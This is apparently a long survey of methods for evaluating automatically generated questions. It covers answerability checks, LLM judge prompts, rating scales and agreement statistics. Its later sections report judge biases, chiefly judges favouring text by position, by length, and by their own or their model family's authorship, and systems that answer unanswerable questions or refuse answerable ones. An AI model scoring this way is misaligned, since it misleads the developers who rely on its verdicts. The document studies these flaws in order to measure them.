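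Checking whether a question leads to the intended answer is easier than checking whether it is answerable, because the program can compare its answer with the intended one. A question is answerable if the passage supports any answer to it. The question about Duquesne's men, written for the answer "40", got top marks for answerability but should fail a test that compares answers. A low score on such a test can therefore mean either that the passage has no answer or that it has a different one. To measure answerability itself, the program would have to recognise when the passage has no answer.

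People rated the questions GPT-3.5 wrote without examples in its prompt slightly above average for answerability (2.82, against an average of 2.79) but lowest of all fifteen sets for answer consistency (2.16). These questions also had the lowest average RQUGE score. A developer who read RQUGE as a measure of answerability would reject this system for the wrong reason. That might not matter for quiz questions, which have to match an intended answer, but it would matter for suggested questions, which usually don't have one.

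RQUGE can also give low scores to questions that are too hard for its answering model. It ranks the human-written references eleventh of the fifteen sets, below every fine-tuned model, although people rated them second for answer consistency. Many of the references combine facts from two texts, and the answering model may fail to find the answer. Fu and colleagues also found that RQUGE gives high scores to questions that people rated 3 for answer consistency, but doesn't distinguish between the lower ratings of 1 and 2.

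### How the answering model can mislead

Suppose a conference guide contains the sentence "The summit takes place in Paris", and a system writes the question "What is the capital of France?" for the answer "Paris". The answering model returns "Paris" from memory, so the question passes even though nothing in the guide indicates that Paris is the capital.

Asking the question again without the guide would flag it, because the model would still answer "Paris". But this check also flags good questions. If the guide said "Paris, the capital of France", the question would be answerable from the text, but the model would know the answer anyway. Many questions about well-known subjects will fail this check because large language models already know the answers.

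Changing the passage is more informative. If the guide now reads "The summit takes place in Lyon", a model that reads it will answer "Lyon" to "Which city hosts the summit?" It will still answer "Paris" to the question about the capital, which shows that this answer doesn't come from the guide. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also replaces correct answers in passages with plausible wrong ones. The models in that study were supposed to notice the problem and decline to answer, and judging by the title, instructions in the prompt were not enough to make them do so. In an answerability test, the evaluator instead wants the model to follow the altered text.

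The answering model can also guess what a vague question means. Suppose the only opening time in the guide is "Badge collection opens at seven on Monday", and the system writes "When does it open?" The model answers "at seven", which matches the intended answer. But an attendee who sees the question in a list of suggestions can't tell what "it" refers to. The test misses this fault because the passage supplies the missing information, as a picture of a cat did for Nema and Khapra's raters.

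RQUGE shows the same weakness with questions that contain a wrong name. One passage explains the Kuznets curve, the idea that inequality first rises and then falls as an economy develops. Mohammadshahi and colleagues changed a question about it to ask what "the Piketty curve says", although the economist Thomas Piketty disputes the idea. The question still scored 4.65 out of 5, presumably because the model ignored the name and found the only available answer. When the researchers compared corrupted questions with harmless paraphrases, RQUGE scored the paraphrase higher about 76% of the time if the corruption was a negation, but only 57% of the time if it was a swapped name, compared with 50% for guessing.

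One defence against vague questions is to test them on the whole document collection instead of the source passage. A search for "When does it open?" would then return opening times for the exhibition hall, the restaurant and many other things. Another defence is to screen the wording separately. *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a language model to reject vague questions and those with phrases like "according to the text", which make no sense to someone without the text. The model is also instructed to reject any answer that the text doesn't fully support.

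Finally, a correct answer may score poorly because of its wording. If the intended answer to "When does badge collection open?" is "seven on Monday" and the model says "7 a.m.", the two have no words in common, so both exact match and F1 are 0. "Seven on Tuesday" shares two of its three words with the intended answer and gets an F1 of 0.67, though it gives the wrong day. *CLEV* (2025), a paper on judging free-form answers, notes that scores based on word vectors, such as BERTScore, also struggle with open-ended text. A trained scorer like RQUGE's or a language model like PMAN's handles different wording better, but PMAN's errors show that it can be too lenient.

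Answers from memory and lucky guesses raise a system's score, while missed matches lower it. These errors can cancel out, so a plausible average doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right. Reading a few dozen passes and failures by hand is the simplest way to find out which kind of error is more common.

### Checking suggested questions against the system's documents

The answering test works well for suggested questions, because the system must be able to answer them and the evaluator can run the system. Roemmele and colleagues ran every generated question through their answering model before showing it, even when the question was written for a known answer, and kept only those for which the model found an answer in the document. When a suggestion has no intended answer, the evaluator can check whether the documents support the system's answer, but not whether it is the right one.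 *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* links each question in its test set to its source passage, which makes both checks possible.

A system can also use its past successes and failures to predict which questions it can answer. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an assistant that searches documents and carries out set procedures called workflows. The researchers label queries by whether the assistant could answer them and add an explanation to each. When a user asks for something the assistant can't do, a language model uses labelled examples of both kinds to write a similar query that should work. Running the new query before showing it would test more directly whether the assistant can answer it, but would take longer.

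This check depends on the system noticing when it has no answer. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared ways of finding information in a long document, and five of its 51 questions had no answer in it. A system that retrieved passages by similarity of meaning answered four of the five anyway. Two other systems answered none of them, but one of these also refused to answer eight questions that did have an answer. Five questions are too few to rank the systems, but the results show why an evaluator has to count both kinds of error.

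*PeerQA* (2025) shows that a cautious filter can discard many answerable questions. Its questions come from peer reviews of scientific papers, and 383 of the 495 are answerable. In one test, a small Llama 3 model given ten retrieved passages classified 153 of the answerable questions as answerable, along with 29 of the 112 unanswerable ones. Filtering with this model would raise the share of answerable questions from 77% to 84%, but discard 60% of the answerable ones. Even when given exactly the right evidence, the model recognised only 45% of the answerable questions.

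More recent results are better, though the tasks differ. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instructed a Llama 3.1 model to output "No answer" if the retrieved texts lacked the evidence. The model correctly judged whether a question was answerable in 83.2% of cases.

Researchers have also looked for signs of unanswerability inside the model. Before a language model writes a response, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes how to find a direction in the space of these numbers that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. An evaluator can then classify a new question by its position along that direction, without relying on the model to respond that it can't answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which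 companies generally don't provide for closed models.

Before relying on any such filter, an evaluator should test it on questions already known to be answerable or unanswerable. Answerable ones are easy to collect. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used a simple method to make unanswerable ones, which was to copy maths and science problems and delete everything before the final question, including the information needed to answer it. According to the paper's full title, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, fail on unanswerable questions. The evaluator should also test a suggestion filter on harder cases, such as questions on a topic the documents cover that involve a detail they never mention, because a good question generator is more likely to make that kind of mistake.

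### Why the test doesn't work for clarifying questions

If an assistant asks "Are you looking for pictures of South Africa?", only the user knows the answer, so the documents can't contain it. An answering model might find the answer in the user's request, but that would count against the question.

Some evaluations give the answering model a description of the user instead of a document. The system in *NeSy-RAG* (2026) asks yes-or-no follow-up questions to find out whether a rule applies to the user's case. In the evaluation, a language model answers each question from written information about the user. The evaluation can run without real people, but it has the same weakness as other simulated users, because it tests whether the description covers the question. It also leaves out users who misunderstand the question or answer wrongly.

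The evaluator can still use the documents to check whether the system could act on the reply. For the question about South Africa, the evaluator can search the collection for pictures of the country, as if the user had said yes. If a question offers several options, each needs its own search.

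## Asking a language model to judge the question

Unlike an answering test, a model judge doesn't need a text or a system that contains the answer. Evaluators can therefore also use it for clarifying questions, and to score any property they can put into words. However, the score depends on the wording of the instructions and the rest of the prompt.

### Putting the criterion into words

Some prompts barely describe the criterion. In *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the judge receives a text, a question and its options, and must output 1 if the question's relevance to the text is "appropriate" and 0 if "inappropriate". The prompt doesn't explain what makes a question relevant, so the score depends on how the model interprets "relevant", which may change when the evaluator switches to a newer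 model.

*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of how much model judges favour their own output, gave its human annotators a fuller scale. An answer gets the second-lowest of five marks for completeness if it contains less than half of the necessary information, and the middle mark if it contains about half. Raters don't have to guess what "fair" means, though they still have to decide which information is necessary.

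*There Is No Such Thing as a Dumb Question* (Shin, Kim and Ryu, 2025) presents a rubric for the follow-up questions a system asks during a conversation. Three of its criteria concern the situation (cohesion, answerability and respectfulness) and three concern the purpose (clarity, coherence and informativeness). Each criterion has five levels, each with a description. The rubric also has blanks for the person who will answer and the goal of the conversation, so the judge knows who should be able to answer the question and what it should be useful for.

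In their example, someone who has moved from a county to a city asks a public agency whether they must re-register their car. The human agent asks whether only the address is changing, not the ownership. The researchers wrote two worse questions, one about changing the name on the registration and one about whether the caller likes their new home. With "resolving uncertainty" as the goal, the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the agent's question clearly above the other two. With "icebreaking" as the goal, the question about the new home scored well, while the question about the name still scored poorly. Changing the goal evidently affects the scores, but three questions are too few to show whether the scores match what people think.

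Shin and colleagues then had the judge score 50 questions that a model had written to clear up an uncertain scene. Informativeness averaged 4.86 with a standard deviation of 0.351, so 43 questions must have scored 5 and seven scored 4. Under the rubric, a 5 means that the question "guarantees" the goal, which hardly any question can do. All 50 also scored 5 for clarity. Model judges can therefore produce the same ceiling effect as human raters, even when the rubric describes every level. The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it agreed with human evaluators more than three other models did, but they don't report how much it agreed.

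### What the judge sees

To judge whether a question can be answered from a text, a language model needs the text. To judge whether the system can answer it, the model needs information about what the system's documents cover. For a clarifying question, the evaluator also has to decide whether to give the model the user's actual intent. A model given the intent can recognise a question that matches it, but will also mark down sensible questions about other interpretations, as Wang and colleagues' human raters had to. Otherwise, the model has to guess what the user might want.

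A judge that sees one question at a time can't detect when a system repeats a suggestion in different words. *AURA-QG* (2025), a set of reference-free metrics for questions written from documents, has separate scores for non-redundancy and for how much of the document the questions cover.

The evaluator can also give the judge reference questions that people have already labelled. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, a language model compares each new question with the reference questions. If one of them asks for the same information, the new question gets that reference's label, such as useful or invalid. The model then only has to recognise when two questions ask the same thing. But a new question that matches no reference gets no label, and a good system may produce many of these.

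### A prompt for answerability and one for usefulness

A prompt for answerability from a passage could read as follows, with the passage and the question in place of the words in braces:

> You will see a passage and a question. Decide whether a reader who has only the passage could answer the question.
>
> 3: The passage states the answer, or the answer follows from it without outside knowledge.
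> 2: The passage answers only part of the question, or the question has two possible meanings with different answers.
> 1: The passage does not contain the answer.
>
> First copy the sentences that answer the question, or write "none". Then explain briefly how they answer it. Write only the score on the last line.
>
> Passage: {passage}
> Question: {question}

A question whose answer the reader has to infer gets a 3 under this prompt but might get a 2 under QGEval's instructions, so the scores would not be comparable without changing the prompt. Because the judge must copy its evidence, a program can also check that the copied sentences occur in the passage. This catches invented evidence, but not a real sentence that fails to answer the question.

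A prompt for the usefulness of a clarifying question needs different context:

> A user has sent the request below to a search assistant. The assistant can search only the collection described below. Before searching, it wants to ask the user a question. Judge how much the reply would help it find what the user wants.
>
> 3: Every likely reply would tell the assistant much better what to search for.
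> 2: Some replies would help, but at least one likely reply would leave it almost where it started.
> 1: No likely reply would help, or the request already contains the answer, or most users could not answer.
>
> First list up to four things that people who send this request might want. For each, write the reply that this person would give and say whether it would change the search. Write only the score on the last line.
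>
> Request: {request}
> Collection: {description}
> Question: {question}

For the request about "defender", the question that lists the personality type, the series, the vehicle and the game should get a 3, and the offer to say more about defender should get a 1. For "Zurich zoo", the question about opening hours should get a 2. Listing what users might want makes the judge consider several users instead of one, and it shows the evaluator when the judge has missed an interpretation, which a score alone would not show. For suggested questions, the evaluator would have to rewrite the levels to cover whether the user already knows the answer and whether the system can give it.

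### Rating or choosing

Rating each question separately lets the evaluator discard questions that score below a cutoff, and adding a new system requires scoring only that system's questions. Comparing five systems in pairs takes ten comparisons for each request, and the better question in a pair may still be bad. However, pairwise comparison shows small differences that ratings hide, since two questions that both get a 3 may not be equally good.

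### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes from left to right, so its explanation can influence its score only if it writes the explanation first. G-Eval, a method from 2023, adds to the criterion a list of evaluation steps that the model drafts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) includes a prompt in this form, which asks the judge to read a question and its answer, identify the question's main points, assess how well the answer covers them, and give a score from 1 to 5.

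Listing steps in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge reasons through them. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a fluency prompt with three numbered steps, but the prompt ends by telling the judge to output only a number. Unless the model reasons without showing it before it replies, the steps only make the prompt longer. The prompt also gives 0.75 as an example score on a scale from 0 to 5, and an example that low could pull the scores down.

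Reasoning before answering doesn't always help a judge model. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on long texts. When the model Qwen3-32B answered directly, its average rank correlation was 0.52 with a plain prompt and 0.56 with a rubric. When it reasoned first, the figures were 0.36 and 0.45. An evaluator can easily test a judge with and without reasoning on the same rated questions.

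### Reading the score from probabilities

Before a language model writes each word or number, it assigns a probability to every candidate. G-Eval uses these probabilities to calculate an average instead of taking the single number that the model prints:

score = Σ p(s) × s, over all points s on the scale

Suppose the judge gives one question a probability of 0.70 for a 3, 0.25 for a 2 and 0.05 for a 1, and another question 0.98 for a 3 and 0.02 for a 2. It would normally print "3" for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 2.65 and 2.98. Using these averages helps most when nearly every question gets the top mark. If the provider of a model hides its probabilities, the evaluator can run the same prompt many times and average the scores. Averaging probably adds little when the judge writes a long explanation before scoring, because the explanation has usually settled the score and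 one number gets almost all the probability.

### How long a scale

The evidence on how scale length affects a judge's agreement with humans seems contradictory. In *RECITE* (2026), GPT-4o judged rewritten eligibility criteria. Its weighted kappa with domain experts was 0.694 on a scale from 0 to 4, but its kappa was 0.292 when it labelled the criteria acceptable or unacceptable. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found higher agreement on the shorter scale. On items where all five human annotators agreed, the judge's agreement with them was 0.93 for a yes-or-no label and 0.63 for a rating on a longer scale. Having the judge explain its ratings lowered the second figure to 0.56.

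The choice of statistic explains much of the difference in agreement between two-label and five-label scales. With weighted kappa, a 2 against a 3 counts as only a small disagreement, but it becomes a complete disagreement if the scores are reduced to two labels and the cutoff for "acceptable" falls between them. Plain agreement is easier to reach with two labels than with five, because guessing matches half the time if the labels are equally common. A yes-or-no label makes sense for filtering questions, and a longer scale makes more sense for ranking them.

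The longer scale may also work better for human annotators. *Beyond Factual QA* (2026), which builds on QGEval's criteria to evaluate questions about mentoring, switched from a three-point scale to a five-point scale because annotators in its pilot studies agreed less when using three points.

### The QGEval test and newer judges

Fu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge the answerability of 450 QGEval questions, which were all the questions written from 30 of the passages. They tested only this criterion on part of the data to save money. They used each model with a direct prompt and with G-Eval, and compared the results with those of the three best reference-free metrics on the same questions.

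| | Pearson correlation with human answerability ratings |
|---|---|
| GPTScore | 0.187 |
| GPT-3.5, direct prompt | 0.195 |
| UniEval | 0.215 |
| GPT-3.5, G-Eval | 0.228 |
| RQUGE | 0.250 |
| GPT-4, direct prompt | 0.296 |
| GPT-4, G-Eval | 0.356 |

With 450 questions and a measured correlation of 0.296, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.21 to 0.38. The improvement from G-Eval is smaller than that range, but both models improved, so luck is a less likely explanation.

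Disagreement among the human raters explains only part of the low figures. If the first-round alpha of 0.354 is the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 3 × 0.354 / (1 + 2 × 0.354) = 0.62. A judge that knew the true answerability of every question could then reach a correlation of about √0.62, or 0.79. GPT-4's correlation was less than half of that.

The GPT-4 version in this test dates from late 2023, so the figures are out of date. In *ErrEval*, Fu and colleagues proposed giving the judge an explicit diagnosis of a question's errors. The best judge in that paper reached 0.46, a clear improvement but still far below 0.79.

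*STRIVE* (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 score 200 quiz questions and counted how often a model gave exactly the same score as human experts. The best set-up matched the experts on 74.5% of the questions for grammar, 71% for appropriateness, 63% for relevance and 61% for novelty. The judge matched the experts more often when it revised its scores using feedback than when it scored only once. These percentages don't account for agreement by chance, which would be high for grammar if nearly every question is grammatical.

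In *Savaal*, GPT-4o's scores did not align with experts' scores on 420 questions about doctoral dissertations. The contrast with *STRIVE* may come from the material, because judging whether a question tests a dissertation's central idea requires understanding the dissertation.

### Three copies of one judge

*AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge clarifying questions for requests from the ClariQ dataset. Some were the human-written questions in ClariQ, and four systems generated the rest. GPT-Baseline wrote ten questions for each request at a fixed setting. GPT-Temp did the same at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. GPT-Facet listed possible facets of the request and then wrote a question for each. The Llama 3.1 system wrote questions from facets that GPT-3.5 had listed.

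The judge, CrowdLLM, consists of three copies of GPT-4o with temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, meant to imitate a strict, a typical and a lenient crowd worker. Each copy rated every question from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with a separate prompt for each criterion so that one rating would not influence the next. Each copy then rated overall quality, using a final prompt that included the other six ratings.

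The copies agreed closely. These are the weighted kappas for four of the seven scores, by the source of the questions:

| | GPT-Baseline | GPT-Facet | GPT-Temp | Llama 3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Clarity | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Overall quality | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

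Siro and colleagues attribute the lower values to the copies' different temperatures, saying that those at higher temperatures accepted abstract details as specific and slightly ambiguous questions as clear.

They then had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rank 200 questions from each source. Each worker saw a request with one question from each source, in random order, and ranked the five from most to least helpful. Three workers ranked each set. The workers and the judge both put GPT-Temp first and the human-written questions last. The workers gave the human-written questions an average rank of 4 out of 5, and the judge scored them 4.2 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 8.4 for GPT-Temp.

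This agreement is limited. Two random rankings of five sources would have the same first and last place one time in twenty. The three copies also disagreed about the rest of the order, and one put GPT-Facet ahead of GPT-Temp. The comparison covers whole sources, so it doesn't show whether the judge would agree with people about a particular question.

People and the judge may both have preferred the models' questions because of their format. About 81% of the human-written questions invited a yes or a no, while about 73% of those from GPT-Temp offered several options, and a chosen option usually gives a system more information than a "no". The GPT-Temp questions were also longer, averaging 15.7 words against 9.7 for the human-written ones, and both the workers and the judge may have preferred more elaborate questions.

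In a search experiment in the same paper, GPT-Temp's lead over the human-written questions was much smaller than one might expect from the judge's ratings of 8.4 and 4.2. The researchers added each question and a simulated reply to the request, then measured how near the top of the results the relevant documents came, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a keyword search and the top five results, GPT-Temp scored 0.199 and the human-written questions 0.193. With a BERT model ranking the documents, the scores were 0.296 and 0.259.

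### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Siro and colleagues also compared simulated replies to the clarifying questions with human-written replies. The three copies and three crowd workers each chose the better reply or called the two equal. The paper gives the number of pairs as 200 in one place and 100 in another.

| | Copies agreed with each other | Judge agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
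| Naturalness | 89% | 53% |
| Relevance | 86% | 73% |
| Overall quality | 79% | 75% |
| Usefulness | 73% | 68% |

The copies of the judge agreed with each other most on naturalness, where they agreed with people least. The judge found the simulated reply more natural in 55% of cases, the human reply in 38%, and the two equal in only 7%. People split almost evenly across the same three options, at 34%, 32% and 34%. Given these shares, the judge and the people could have agreed on at most about 73% of the pairs. If both had chosen at random in these proportions, they would have agreed on about 33%. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.30 for naturalness and, by the same calculation, 0.52 for usefulness. Siro and colleagues suspect that the judge favours text written by a model.

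All three copies have the same training and receive the same prompt, so they share any mistaken preference. If GPT-4o tends to rate longer replies as more natural, all three copies will too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A higher temperature makes a copy's choice of words more random, but it doesn't give the copy the different knowledge and preferences a second person would have.

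Averaging several judges removes only the part of their errors that they don't share. If n judges make errors of the same size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging the scores of three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 removes only 7% of a single judge's error variance. With a correlation of 0.3, it removes 47%. Averaging a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.9 would still leave 90% of the error variance.

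A model can score consistently and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored the same responses three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's scores correlated better with human ratings. On reasoning tasks, LLaMA-3-8B's correlation with human ratings was close to zero (0.076).

Using different models should help more. One method in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes the majority label from several models and kinds of prompt. However, models from different companies can also share errors. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark of mental health support, found that the scores of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally correlated more with each other than with human scores. The researchers leave open whether the models detect something real that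 people miss.

### Checks on clarifying questions since then

In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) trained a small model to decide whether to answer a request directly or ask a clarifying question first. They used GPT-5 to compare its outputs with those of each rival system. GPT-5 saw the request and the two outputs without the systems' names, and returned a win, a tie or a loss. Three experts and a group of general users made the same comparisons on 100 randomly chosen requests for each rival.

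People's verdicts followed the same trend as GPT-5's. CLAIM won more often than it lost against most rivals, and tied more often with the stronger ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 and the people agree, but the totals alone can't establish this. If both gave CLAIM 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses, they could have agreed on all 100 requests or on none, because the 50 that GPT-5 scored as wins could be the same 50 that people scored as ties or losses. To measure agreement, an evaluator has to compare the verdicts request by request.

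The verdicts also don't always show whether CLAIM won because it asked a better question or because it was right to ask at all, since some systems answer a request directly when others ask a question about it.

Yang and colleagues also used a language model for a narrower task, to check whether a question asks about the same missing information as the reference question. On one dataset, Qwen3-14B's questions did in 19% of cases and Qwen3-32B's in 60%. The word-vector similarity between the generated and reference questions was 0.54 and 0.74 respectively, so this measure gave a moderate score even to a system that usually asked about different information from the reference. The model judge separates the two systems much better, though it still marks down a good question about a different gap in the request.

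Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025), in *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three roles. One copy asked clarifying questions about vague supply-chain requests such as "What is the forecast?", a second played the user, and a third judged the finished conversation. The judge also saw the full request the simulated user had in mind, such as a forecast for a certain product at a certain warehouse next month. Across 200 conversations, the judge gave the questions 4.48 out of 5 for relevance and judged that 87% of the conversations ended with the right request.

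One of the researchers scored 50 of the conversations for completeness, meaning whether the system had asked about everything that was missing. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the researcher's, the highest for any judge in these studies. The task helps to explain this, because the judge had the full request to compare with and took off a point for each violation, much like working through a checklist. A single annotator who knows the rubric well is also easier to match than a panel of outside annotators. The researchers did not check the judge's scores for relevance or clarity, so the correlation applies only to completeness.

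Giving the judge the full request also reduces the problems caused by using one model in every role. In some conversations, the simulated user asked for a forecast for "the upcoming summer month", and the copy of the model asking the questions did not check whether this meant June, July or August. A judge without the full request might have made the same mistake, but the full request specified "June 2025", so the judge could detect that the exact month was missing.

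Another option is to judge the answer the user finally gets instead of the question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared the answers that resulted from two ways of asking. They called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the same answer as the model judge 41 times, or 72%, with a margin of error from 59% to 82%. The judge does better than chance, but the 72% excludes the comparisons in which people saw no difference.

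### Answerability and usefulness compared

When a language model judges whether a text answers a question, an evaluator can check the verdict against the text. When GPT-4, the judge in PMAN, accepted bad questions, anyone could confirm each mistake by reading the passages. A judge can also quote its evidence. Stronger models should misread less often, as the progress since GPT-4 on the QGEval ratings suggests.

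To judge usefulness, a language model has to imagine a user, as human raters do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model and eight people with experience of teaching maths rated tutoring responses. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and theirs was 0.71 for overall quality and 0.79 for how caring the response was, but 0.54 for usefulness. Tutoring responses raise the same difficulty as questions, because a response is useful only to a particular pupil. Siro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people judged the usefulness of system responses better than language models did.

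The correlation of 0.54 for usefulness is higher than any judge's correlation for answerability on QGEval, but this doesn't mean judges are better at judging usefulness. The ceiling effect in QGEval lowers every correlation with its ratings, and the tutoring responses may have varied much more. A fair comparison of the two properties would require the same questions, judge and raters.

*Play Favorites* found that language model judges correlated better with people on the criteria on which people agreed with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, the judge's agreement with people also depended heavily on how many of the five annotators agreed. If people disagree as much as Levy and colleagues' raters did about which of two questions was the better next move, a judge that contradicts one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

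A judge's usefulness score may also reflect a general impression of quality. In *AGENT-CQ*, usefulness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with overall quality, compared with 0.85 for clarity and 0.81 for staying on topic. These correlations are partly due to the design, because the prompt for overall quality included the other ratings. However, it also included the complexity rating, which had a correlation of only 0.08. To test whether a judge measures usefulness in particular, an evaluator can give it questions that are clear and on topic but useless, such as "Would you like to know more about defender?", and check whether the usefulness score drops.

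## Known errors of language-model judges

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, looked for three systematic errors in language-model judges. To test whether order matters, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to choose between the two similar answers. Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all strongly favoured one position, usually the first. To test for a preference for length, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded them with repetition. They also suspected that judges favour their own answers, but had too little data to decide.

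All three errors still occur in judges from 2025 and 2026, and later studies also report leniency, sensitivity to prompt wording, and anchoring on labels. Most of the measurements were made on summaries, answers or database records. The errors probably affect judgements of questions too, but their size may differ, so an evaluator has to repeat the tests on questions.

### Order of presentation

Swapping two candidates in the prompt can't change which of them is better. If a judge picks whichever comes first in both orders, one of its verdicts must be wrong, and an evaluator can discover this without any human ratings. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran this test on summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges compared the summaries in pairs and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers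 also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries. These are the shares of pairs for which a judge picked the same position both times:

| Judge | Article before: first position twice | Article before: second position twice | Article after: first position twice | Article after: second position twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
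| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the same position both times for 53% of the pairs, and that position was almost always the first. Random guessing would also repeat a position for half of the pairs, but it would favour both positions equally. In seven of the eight settings, the favoured position was the one next to the article, so moving the article changes which position is favoured.

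Position bias can have a large effect on a comparison of systems. If two systems are equally good and an evaluator always shows system B second, with the article after the summaries, GPT-5-mini would choose B about 66% of the time. It would choose B in the 40.2% of pairs where it always picks the second position, and in about half of the 51.4% where its choice doesn't depend on position.

The direction of position bias also changes from study to study. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model gave conflicting verdicts for the two orders in 329 cases and favoured the second position in 273 of them. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave conflicting verdicts in 908 cases, favouring the second position in 794 and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 conflicts and no comparable preference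 for either position. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a published figure to correct for a judge's bias.

Zarei and colleagues think that judges choose by position when they see little difference in quality. But the pairs with conflicting verdicts were hardly more alike than the others (their average word-vector similarity was 0.876, against 0.868), so removing near-duplicates won't avoid the problem.

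The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same candidate wins both times. This doubles the number of judgements and can leave few usable verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the two orders gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with a small Qwen model and 76% with Llama 3 8B.

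Letting the judge declare a tie does not reliably stop it from giving conflicting verdicts when the order of a pair is reversed. In Zarei and colleagues' test, conflicts became more common in six of eight settings when the judge could answer "equal", because it often called a pair equal in one order and chose a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option for only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its conflicts rose from 53% to 70% with the article first, so mentioning the option changed its other choices.

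When judges assessed one criterion at a time, having them first write an analysis of each summary and allowing them to declare a tie reduced conflicts by 44% to 65%. However, the judges called half to two thirds of the pairs equal in both orders, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of pairs. Ties may be correct for near-identical summaries, but they are little help to a developer who wants to detect a small improvement in a question generator. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether the remaining verdicts were correct.

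### Length

Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then set a target length for each summary and had a program count the words and send the summary back to the model until it was close enough to the target. With this control, the longer summary won 57%, and the average gap was about one word.

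Some of the original preference for longer summaries may have been justified, since a longer summary can contain more facts. Longer questions can also be better. For example, "Do you mean the television series or the vehicle?" is a better question than "What do you mean?" Forcing all questions to the same length would therefore remove real differences in quality.

A better test for questions is to add words that don't change the meaning. For example, an evaluator can put "To help me find the most relevant information for you" before "Are you looking for pictures of South Africa?" If the score rises, the judge rewards padding. If it falls, the judge may be penalizing wordiness, as many users would.

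*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the size of the preference varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's model may not work for another's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, controlling for length barely changed the correlation between judges and people, which fell from 0.275 to 0.265 for one judge and rose from 0.340 to 0.364 for the other.

Human ratings won't always expose a judge's bias towards longer text. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also rated longer summaries higher, and De Lima and Yang suspected the same of their crowd workers. If the human raters and the judge share this bias, their scores may agree closely without reflecting what users want.

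### Text like the judge's own

A judge may prefer text that resembles what it would have written. One proposed explanation involves perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes research suggesting that judges favour text with low perplexity, which includes their own output. It also cites studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data, so a multilingual assistant's questions may get different scores in different languages even when they are equally good.

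A judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount.

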